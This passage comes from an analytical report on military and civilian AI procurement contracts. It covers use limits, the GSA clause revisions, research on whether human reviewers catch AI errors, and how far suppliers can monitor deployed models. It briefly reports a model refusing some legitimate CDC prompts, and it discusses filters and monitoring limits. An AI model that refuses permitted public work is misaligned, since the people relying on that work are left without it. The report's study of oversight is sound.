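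They are probably right about the published wording. "Applicable law" ordinarily means the law that applies when somebody acts, and one party's intention does not change that unless the other party shared it. OpenAI's best textual support is the contract's citation of a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests a fixed version. Howard and Versweyveld read that sentence as a description of the directive rather than a promise to keep following it. Either way, the directive concerns weapons, and the wording on high-stakes decisions has no date. In its published explanation, OpenAI claims to preserve only the rules on surveillance and weapons.

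The cases give weaker support to the broader claim that no contract could hold the government to today's standard. In *Mottley*, a new law forbade what the contract required. OpenAI worries about the reverse, that a later law or policy might permit what the old one forbade. If Congress repealed a rule that an official must approve a dismissal, a department could still keep a contractual promise to have an official approve dismissals without breaking the law. In *Winstar*, Congress was free to change the accounting rules, but the Court held the government liable to the institutions for breaking its promise.

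The greater weakness is that the department can change its policies without Congress. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted by Howard and Versweyveld, sees the duty to follow department policy as the only real restriction beyond obeying the law, and notes that the department can change its policies "whenever it wants". Suppose a department policy requires an officer to approve every withdrawal of a security clearance. If a new secretary cancels that policy by memo, the clause allows the model to withdraw clearances alone the next day, unless another rule requires a person's approval. The government would not need the sovereign acts doctrine, because it would not have broken the contract.

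A supplier can avoid most of this by writing out the requirement instead of citing the rule that contains it. A clause that reads "an officer must approve every withdrawal of a security clearance" would still apply after the memo. It would not stop the law from changing or Congress from adding stricter rules.

### The contract papers released in September

A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit made more of the Pentagon's contracts public in September 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Each deal dated from July 2025 and was worth up to $200 million.

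The government completely redacted the "System Oversight" section of a 27 February amendment to OpenAI's contract. The section might specify who has to approve high-stakes decisions, or concern something else, such as server access. The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers from Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks, so the difference may mean little.

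Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, including the one on high-stakes automated decisions. The clause OpenAI has published is narrower than that red line. Without the full text, outsiders can't tell whether the agreement has further wording on these decisions or Evans was summarising the published clause loosely.

The parties also dispute the status of one released document, which describes models for national security work that have "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they seldom decline a request. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contract version containing the phrase. OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase, that the released document was an earlier draft, and that the final agreement omits the phrase.

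The government's account of the document changed within days. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and it reported that a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that confirmation. The lawyer then said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The February amendment for classified networks has a section with the same heading as the one that contained the phrase, but the government redacted that section's text.

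The papers therefore show that the department wanted a model that would rarely refuse, but they do not prove that OpenAI accepted the phrase. They also help the case for public law, though the government may not have intended this. Anyone can read a statute, whereas the government says its own lawyer confirmed the wrong text of this contract.

### Google's reported terms

Google signed its own agreement for classified work in April 2026, the same day more than 600 employees published a letter opposing such contracts. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, which relies on reporting by The Information, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract describes the system as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The reported terms contain no equivalent of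 OpenAI's wording on high-stakes decisions.

Bullock told The Information that the wording "is not intended for, and should not be used for" has no legal weight. It signals that such a use would be unwelcome but does not make the use a breach of contract. The agreement also denies Google any right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions by the government.

Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its own filters, which may be the most important difference between the two deals. OpenAI could in principle configure its system to decline a use that its contract permits, whereas Google has apparently promised to help remove such a block. An unnamed source confirmed the "all lawful use" term to Axios for *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, but the filter provision comes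 only from The Information's report.

On high-stakes decisions, though, the contracts differ less in practice than OpenAI's red line suggests. Under both, the department may let a model decide alone if no law or policy requires a person. If a law or policy does require one, the department would violate it by letting the model decide alone under either contract, but only OpenAI has a published clause it could rely on to object.

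### The GSA clause, from March to October

The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, tried to write similar terms for civilian contracts. Its clause has gone through three public versions.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic had objected to this condition in its dispute with the Pentagon. The draft also barred the system from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and overrode any conflicting supplier terms.

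The ban on refusals did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights (the numbers set during training), so a supplier could presumably have kept a tendency to refuse that the model had learned in training. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) concluded that the rule would instead affect filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is answering and go beyond what the law requires.

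The draft could have applied to the county housing office as well as federal departments, because it defined "Government" as any body entitled to buy through the GSA, which for some technology purchases includes state and local governments. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review each adverse recommendation. That requirement would probably have counted as a discretionary policy, so the system could not have declined to recommend refusals on the ground that the county was ignoring it.

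The draft required suppliers to provide "a means for the Government to implement human oversight", including a record of the system's intermediate steps. That record would help a caseworker find out why the model had flagged the cousin's payment. But the draft did not require the agency to exercise that oversight.

Small firms had their own reason to object. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells the Department of Veterans Affairs a document tool built on another company's model. The small company would have had to guarantee that the model's provider obeyed the whole clause, even though the small company had bought access on standard online terms it could not negotiate.

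After heavy criticism from industry, the GSA published a revision on 17 June. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, the revision dropped the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals. The new licence covered only the product's commercially available features, and only for the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order.

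The GSA issued the current version at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may now suspend use of a model at any time. A contractor must also give notice within seven days of a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. Her account of the October changes does not mention that the licence for any lawful purpose or the ban on refusals was restored, so both have probably stayed out.

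The clause still takes precedence over conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

| Subject | March draft | June revision | October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of work in the contract or order | No reported return to any lawful purpose |
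| Refusals based on supplier policies | Prohibited | Not prohibited | No reported prohibition |
| Conflict with supplier terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
| Suspension by the government | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |

A supplier's restriction on high-stakes decisions can therefore survive if nothing in the clause conflicts with it. That may depend on how the agency describes the work. A policy that requires human review is compatible with an order for "help with assessing housing claims". But if the order is for "automated determination of eligibility", the agency could argue that the supplier has sold that use and that the supplier's online policy conflicts with the licence. A supplier that wants the restriction to hold should write it into the order.

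Reaction to the October version was mostly more favourable. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called it a significant improvement. Anex-Ries still saw room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor", because the clause requires reasonable efforts to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, which an administration could interpret politically. Terms that deny suppliers a veto can also give the government more influence over what the model produces.

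### Who decides what is lawful

The government made this argument most bluntly in its dispute with Anthropic over two other limits, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) quotes the administration's complaint that Anthropic wanted "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The department designated the company a supply chain risk in March and moved to ban it from government use. A federal judge overturned the designation in August.

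A supplier can answer that declining to sell is not a veto. The department was free to use other companies' models, and OpenAI, Google and xAI all signed. This answer is weaker if every capable supplier imposes the same limit, or if an agency depends on one model. A county that runs its benefit payments through a model cannot replace it in a week, so if the supplier ended the contract over a breach, claimants could be harmed before any official was.

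Critics of all-lawful-purposes clauses mainly object that the executive gets to judge whether its own conduct is lawful. Laperruque points out that the US government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a surveillance statute. He also recalls secret legal memos from 2001 that officials treated as law for years before the government withdrew them as unsound.

Benefit systems have had the same problem. An all-lawful-purposes clause would have prohibited Australia's Robodebt scheme from the first debt letter, because its income averaging was unlawful. But the clause would probably not have stopped the scheme, since the government did not concede that the averaging was unlawful until 2019. A supplier that objected in 2016 would have been arguing about social security law with the department that administered it. A term requiring an official to check each debt against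 payslips would have been much easier to enforce.

The law may also require a person to approve a decision without requiring real review. Laperruque cites Lavender, an Israeli military system that generated targets. Staff spent less than a minute on each target, and one described adding no value "apart from being a stamp of approval". A clause that requires human approval only where the law does would allow the same cursory review unless the law defined what the person had to do.

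Supporters of the public law view can reply that public law eventually stopped several of these systems. Courts blocked the Arkansas formula and SyRI, and Michigan and Australia paid compensation, which no usage policy would have provided. A supplier with a $200 million contract also has a strong reason not to accuse its customer of a breach. These are good reasons to keep public remedies whatever the contract contains, but a contractual limit could still be useful in the years before a court rules.

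Laperruque himself thinks public debate should settle questions of this size, not "opaque contract provisions" negotiated between companies and the government. He and the government agree that private companies should not have the last word, but they disagree about what should happen while no law sets the limit. In the spring of 2026, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, to give an operator at least a moment to think. Unlike any of the laws on meaningful review, the rule would set a minimum time for human control, but five seconds would be too short to review a housing file.

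A supplier could meet much of the democratic objection without agreeing to every lawful purpose. It could lift its restriction where a statute specifically authorises the automated decision and guarantees notice, reasons and an appeal, much as Article 22 of the GDPR makes an exception for authorising laws with suitable safeguards. An internal memo or the mere absence of a law against the decision would not be enough. An elected body could then overrule the supplier, but only openly and for a named kind of decision. The supplier would still have to judge whether a statute's safeguards were good enough, so it would keep some of the private power criticised in the fifth view.

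## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Where people draw the line depends partly on whether they think human reviewers catch the model's errors. Those who would accept real review expect a caseworker with enough time and evidence to notice when the model is wrong. Green expects that she usually won't, so he wants the agency to justify the system before anyone uses it. Michigan's error rate was lower in cases with staff involved, but the state did not assign cases at random, so the difference doesn't settle the question.

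Office records usually show how often officials departed from the system's output, but rarely whether that output was wrong. In experiments, researchers know the right answers, so they can count the errors that reviewers catch. But these reviewers are often students or volunteers who work for an afternoon, and their mistakes don't harm anyone.

### How often officials depart from the output

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to help. Staff asked set questions and chose from fixed answers, with 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that a third of people ended up in profile III, the group with restricted access to job programmes. Staff could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, says they did so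 in less than 1% of cases.

Staff appear to accept most scores from two Spanish risk-assessment systems. Police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers may raise a score they think is too low, but an outside audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 found that they kept the automatic score in about 95 per cent of cases. Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending, and staff reportedly disagreed with it about 3 per cent of the time.

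Staff probably rubber-stamped some of these outputs, but the figures don't show how many errors they missed, because nobody knows how many outputs were wrong. If RisCanvi was wrong in 3 per cent of cases and staff changed exactly those, they caught every error. If it was wrong in 20 per cent, they missed at least 17 of every 20 errors. The Polish figure is even harder to interpret because, as HIIG notes, the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. A clerk who saw a mistake may have chosen not to correct it for that reason.

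The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend cases for immigration enforcement. Documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International reportedly show that staff must give a written explanation for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The Home Office has a sensible reason to want explanations for rejections, since they could help it improve the tool, but requiring them only for rejections makes agreeing less work. In the county housing office, where the caseworker has a minute per claim, a two-minute explanation would use up the time for two other claims.

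ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used a system called PxDx to reject more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to assess a patient's medical need. The software compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and doctors could sign the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and did not stop patients from receiving care.

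Other officials have caught errors in practice. Staff at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time the tool miscalculated some scores. Researchers who later compared the wrong scores with the correct ones found that staff had appropriately overridden the tool in most of the affected cases, and were particularly good at catching reports whose risk the score had understated. Staff could check the score against other information about each family, including what the caller had said.

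Officials' descriptions of their work also suggest that blind deference is less common than critics fear. Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* reports interviews with frontline officials about their use of algorithmic tools. Most combined the tool with their own judgment, some ignored it, and few simply deferred to it. But people may not notice when they defer, so interviews are weaker evidence on this point than the Allegheny records.

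### Law students checking an AI's legal advice

The most relevant recent experiment concerns debt cases in Los Angeles. When a person sued over a debt does not respond, the company suing can ask for a default judgment, which lets it collect without a trial. Court staff must first check more than a dozen legal requirements, with about four minutes per case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Four per cent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and in another 10 per cent the amount should have been lower. People had reviewed these cases without a machine, so the results provide a baseline for judging how well people review a machine's work.

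The researchers then built an assistant using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025. For each requirement, it recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and linked its explanation to highlighted quotes and tables in the original documents. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly gave some of them the assistant, and asked each student to review 12 cases in at most ten minutes each.

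Students with the assistant judged about 94 per cent of requirements correctly, compared with 88 per cent for those without it, and took about a quarter less time. The assistant most improved their detection of defects where a company had asked the court for more than it had claimed in its original complaint. Unaided students caught 11 of 18 such requests, and students with the assistant caught 17. Students with the assistant also caught most of its mistakes, but they sometimes accepted an error that unaided students had avoided.

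The assisted students did not do better on every check. Each group found only three of six cases in which the company had failed to prove that it owned the debt. The assisted students found 12 of 19 defects involving the debtor's address, and the unaided students found 13. These numbers are too small to show that the assistant did harm, but they don't support the idea that an assisted reviewer will find every error.

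One rule of the experiment may also have helped the assisted group. If a student ran out of time, the website recorded the unfinished requirements as satisfied, so a slow reviewer could miss a defect without having looked for it. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from speed, which would still matter to a court with four minutes per case.

The task suited review well because each question was narrow, the answer was usually somewhere in the file, and the assistant cited the page. The housing claim is harder because no document in the file shows that the cousin was repaying a loan. A caseworker could follow every link to the bank statement, confirm that the payment exists, and still refuse the claim.

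### Doctors and a second model

Doctors did much worse when they reviewed AI drafts of messages to patients. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, researchers planted errors in some of the drafts, and the doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of them, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They missed factual errors and omissions at roughly the same rate.

The results may differ from those of the court experiment because the reviewers were asked to do different things. The students had to answer a specific question about each requirement, with the evidence beside it. The doctors had a finished message that read well and needed only their approval, which is closer to what the county caseworker sees. But the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure that this is the reason.

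An agency might respond by having a second model check the first. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this on AI-written clinical notes and found that the checking models were especially poor at noticing what a note had left out. Five kinds of adjustment, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes, did not make them reliable on single notes. The summary in the housing claim had this kind of omission, since it mentioned a payment but not the reason for it.

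### Older experiments with simpler tools

Most experiments on reviewers predate language models or used much simpler software. They are still useful for showing how people treat a machine's advice, but their error rates are specific to the systems of that time.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, is the largest recent study and tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. Some participants had no AI advice, some had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans.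 The researchers told those who received advice which kind of model it came from.

The professionals followed the two models equally often. Even when a model rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. The discriminatory model still changed the results. Participants slightly favoured women without AI, but with this model they favoured men and discriminated against Italians.

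Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms, the opposite of the automatic deference that many laws try to prevent. This is a problem for anyone designing a review, because the reviewers constantly disagreed with the model and its bias still affected the decisions. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the model. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

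Experiments in the Netherlands also found little automatic deference to algorithms. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and they were no more likely to follow it when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction was attributed to an algorithm or an expert. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not replicate this result. The researchers ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which they suspected had made officials more alert to discrimination.

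*'Just like I thought'* (2023) found that frontline officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment. A caseworker who already suspects people with irregular income may therefore question recommendations to grant their claims and accept recommendations to refuse them. Her overrides would make the model's errors worse, even though they would be her own decisions.

A score can also change what a reviewer cares about. Green and Yiling Chen reported in 2021 on an experiment in which 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about pretrial detention and government loans. Risk scores improved their predictions but made them more cautious about lending, which cut the aid they gave by about 8 per cent. The housing score of 82 could have a similar effect, because it measures only the risk of overpayment and the screen shows no measure of the risk that the woman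 will lose her flat.

According to Wilson and colleagues' summary, Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse in decision tasks and when the AI was better than the person. It did better than either alone when the person was at least as good as the AI.

A person and a model together can do worse than the model alone but still better than the person alone. This would be true if a caseworker were right 80 per cent of the time, the model 90 per cent, and the two together 87 per cent. The Los Angeles students were a partial exception to the pattern. The assistant did better than unaided students on all seven requirements, and students who used it did better than the assistant alone on six, although their margin over the assistant was not statistically significant.

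### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

The best evidence against trusting overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city on the US east coast between October 2016 and March 2020. A simple points system estimated the risk that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18 per cent of cases, including more than half of those in which the system recommended detention.

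Judging those overrides is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Comparing a lenient judge's results with a strict algorithm's would also be unfair. The researchers therefore asked how the algorithm would have performed if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge. They estimated the missing outcomes from other judges' cases, since the court's rota assigned cases almost at random.

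Suppose a judge releases 100 of 120 defendants, and 18 of those released miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 100 defendants with the algorithm's lowest risk scores would have led to 16 such cases, the judge's choices have raised the misconduct rate by two percentage points. This measure is the judge's misconduct rate minus the algorithm's rate at the same number of releases. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does, and overrides it only to release more of them, would score zero.

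By this measure, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges did no better than if they had chosen at random. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar risk levels and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

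This doesn't show that judges in general are worse than algorithms. These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. The study also measured only the outcomes that the law told the judges to minimise. A judge deciding on housing assistance would have several aims, and might have no later event, comparable to a missed court date, to reveal a mistake.

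Judges' incentives also affect whether they follow a recommendation. The economist Albright compared bail cases with and without one. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame if something went wrong. In the housing office, the same effect would favour refusal, because a caseworker who grants a claim against the model's advice has to answer for any overpayment, while one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the model.

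Public scrutiny does not necessarily help reviewers catch errors. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. They returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, and the change made little difference to defendants' misconduct.

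### The same override rate can hide good and bad review

Override rates appeal to contract writers because an agency can calculate them from its logs. The bail study shows why a high rate doesn't prove that the review is good. The same is true at the housing office. Suppose its model recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Recommendations overridden | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals reversed | Wrong refusals left |
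|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the files carefully | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides one in ten at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The first two reviewers both override the machine 10 per cent of the time, but the second leaves more than four times as many people wrongly refused. A supplier that demanded a minimum override rate would accept both. Angelova and colleagues also cite research on hiring in which managers who more often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees.

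A low rate is just as ambiguous, since an accurate model leaves a careful reviewer little to correct. A rate of zero across thousands of refusals is still a good reason to investigate, because no known system is that accurate on difficult cases. But finding out whether reviewers are missing errors requires checking whether particular decisions were right.

Rating individual reviewers by their overrides takes a lot of data. Even with nearly 38,000 cases, the bail researchers could estimate what share of judges did worse than the algorithm but generally could not reliably identify them. A county with one caseworker cannot rate her from her ordinary overrides alone.

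### Changes that have improved review

Some experimental evidence supports having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's output. In an experiment that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021, 199 people used AI advice to make meals healthier. Some had to choose for themselves before they saw the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received a recommendation with an explanation, but they liked the designs less. They still followed some wrong advice, and changing a meal is very different from deciding on someone's benefits.

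Preventing a first impression may be easier than undoing one. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which tested ways to help people check an AI that is usually right, says it is far from simple to help judges who can already see the AI's answer. The county could have the caseworker read the payslips and bank statements and record a provisional answer before she sees the score, though this would take longer.

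Showing reviewers the relevant evidence has better support than showing them an explanation. Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, and others in which links to relevant evidence reduced the problem. They also describe an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints with AI help. Highlighting the original text cut the time they needed by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch (2025) lists the belief that explainable AI improves human oversight as a common assumption that deserves scrutiny.

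This suggests that the housing office should replace the paragraph about "possible undeclared income" with a link to the line in the bank statement that shows the payment. The caseworker would at least see the cousin's name and the amount, which might prompt her to ask what the money was for.

**Written reasons for agreeing** have less evidence behind them, and the closest experiments concern accountability more generally. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students in a simulated flight task made fewer errors from over-relying on a computer when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Having to write a reason for each approval might have a similar effect, but reviewers might also repeat the same sentence 420 times. The judges facing re-election were accountable too, and they became more deferential. The effect probably depends on whether reviewers expect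 to answer for the quality of every decision or only for mistakes that could embarrass their office. Asking for reasons whether reviewers agree or disagree would at least remove the bias reportedly built into IPIC.

Smaller caseloads would plausibly help reviewers catch errors, but the evidence is indirect. In the Los Angeles audit, the court rejected none of the 92 sampled requests, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. In the experiment, students without the assistant had up to ten minutes per case and rejected the request in 8 of the 11 cases where they met such a defect. Research assistants who applied the full checklist took about 14 minutes per case, more than three times as long as court staff have.

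The students had other advantages, however. They had just been trained and knew they were supposed to find defects. A proper test would give the same trained staff different numbers of files and compare the errors they missed. Until somebody runs one, the main argument for smaller caseloads is how long the documents take to read.

### When the model is better than the reviewer

These studies provide the least evidence about cases where the model is right more often than the person checking it, which agencies increasingly face. The bail algorithm added up points, and the models in the European experiment were trained on data from 528 people. Even GPT-4.1, which outperformed the unaided law students, is several generations old by late 2026.

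As a model becomes more accurate, a larger share of a reviewer's overrides will be mistakes, even if the reviewer is as skilled as before. Suppose a caseworker reviewing a model's recommended refusals catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverses 5 per cent of the correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 recommended refusals are wrong, she corrects 80 and wrongly reverses 45, so most of her overrides are improvements. If only five are wrong, she corrects four and wrongly reverses about 50, so more than nine in ten of her overrides are mistakes.

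Her review could still be worth having. It lets four families keep assistance they were entitled to, but it also leads to about 50 undeserved grants. If wrongly refusing a family does more than about 12 times as much harm as wrongly granting a claim, the four corrections outweigh the 50 errors, before counting her salary. Reasonable people could disagree about that ratio, and it would be different for a month's heating allowance than for an eviction.

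The example also assumes that she would still catch 80 per cent, which nobody has shown. The errors a very accurate model still makes may be harder to spot, and a reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row may stop checking. The court experiment lasted four hours, including training, so it cannot show how the students would have performed after six months. However, a strong model that cites its evidence might make its remaining errors easier to find.

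A reviewer can also question the person concerned and learn things that aren't in the file. A model may read sixty pages of bank statements more accurately than any caseworker, but the statements may not show why a cousin sent the person money. Reviewers in the experiments above could not contact the person, and the bail judges rarely did. Yet such contact helped Michigan correct some of its findings, and the Amsterdam court gave it weight in the Uber case.

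## Whether a supplier can tell that review is only nominal

A contract can require the caseworker to read the file and question the claimant, but someone has to check whether she did. The supplier is badly placed to do this because it sees at most its model's inputs and outputs, and the review happens afterwards on the customer's own systems.

### What the county's requests reveal

Suppose the county connects directly to the supplier's servers. For the woman's housing claim, the supplier receives a prompt (the text sent to the model) containing her sixty-page file and a request to recommend granting or refusing assistance. The supplier also knows when the prompt arrived, which account sent it and how many similar prompts came that day. If 420 arrive between two and three in the morning, a program probably sent them. If each prompt specifies a one-word answer, another program will probably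 read the answers.

None of this shows that software refused anybody, because an office could prepare its recommendations overnight and review them properly the next day. The supplier can't see whether the caseworker opened the bank statements, what the county finally decided or whether an appeal succeeded. It would learn more if the model also carried out the decision. If a model recommended a refusal and sent the letter four seconds later, nobody could have read the file in between. But an agency could avoid leaving this evidence by having ordinary software send the letters.

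The number of recommendations may be the supplier's most useful clue. If the county receives 100,000 recommendations to refuse each year, and each needs 15 minutes of review, the reviews take 25,000 hours. That would occupy about 16 people reviewing files for seven hours a day, 220 days a year. If the county employs only two reviewers, the supplier can tell without watching them work that most refusals got much less than 15 minutes.

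Automatic filters help less, because a prompt contains the same words whether the caseworker later reviews the answer for twenty minutes or not at all. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, acknowledges that such safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate business need. Mistakes can also disrupt public work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

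### Clouds, resellers and classified networks

An agency often buys a model through other companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the GSA's June draft of its AI clause distinguishes four roles: developing the model, hosting it, adapting it to a particular use, and delivering the finished product. In the county's case, the firm that adapted the model may also have designed the caseworker's screen. If so, it knows that the caseworker has to go through two menus to reach the bank statements. The developer that wrote the use restriction may not know that the county is a customer.

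According to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, US defence and intelligence agencies first used Claude through Palantir, a data analysis company. A supplier that sells through an intermediary has to make it pass the supplier's restrictions on to customers, including any duty to keep records of review.

Cloud companies may deliberately prevent a supplier from seeing how customers use its model. Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for running other companies' models. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that, as a general rule, AWS does not share prompts or outputs with the models' developers, and the developers cannot enter the accounts where their models run. In June 2026 the security research firm Securosis reported an exception for Anthropic's new Fable 5 model. Customers who wanted to use it had to agree to share their prompts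 and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days and to allow human review of flagged material.

The arrangement has since changed. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* now states that AWS itself keeps the Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days and does not share it with the developer. It also states that AWS staff may review traffic flagged by a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as likely misuse. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing. A classifier built to find abuse would be unlikely to flag a polite request to assess a housing claim. Even if it did, the 30 days might run out before anyone heard the woman's appeal.

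On a classified network, a supplier can have almost no view of its model's use and almost no control over it. The California court found that Claude Gov, the version for national security users, runs with a monitoring tool that gives prompts a risk score. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the tool cannot block anything. The company cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model and has no technical means to enforce its usage policy, which is "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic also told an appeals court that it has no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deploys a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

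| Arrangement | What the supplier can usually see |
|---|---|
| Direct connection | Prompts, outputs, times and volumes, for as long as it keeps them |
| Direct connection, nothing retained | Volumes, and whatever an automatic filter catches as it happens |
| Through a cloud company or reseller | Often only total use; the cloud company may hold some prompts |
| Classified network, as with Claude Gov | Nothing directly |
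| Classified cloud, as OpenAI describes its Pentagon deployment | What its classifiers report and its cleared staff may pass on |

In all five, the official's screen, the final decision and the appeal stay hidden unless the customer discloses them.

Anthropic's inability to monitor how the Pentagon used its models helped it in one respect. The Pentagon had called the company a supply chain risk partly on the theory that it kept backdoor access to its models. The government backed away from that theory, and the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. A supplier that built in a way to monitor the department could enforce its limits better, but it would also give the government a more plausible reason to distrust it. Anthropic still lost a separate challenge in September, when a federal appeals court in Washington denied its petitions, according to the Civil Rights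 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### What OpenAI can verify at the Pentagon

OpenAI claims it can see much more of its own classified work. In February it said that its deployment would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". It runs the model only in the cloud, with its own classifiers, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work on the project.

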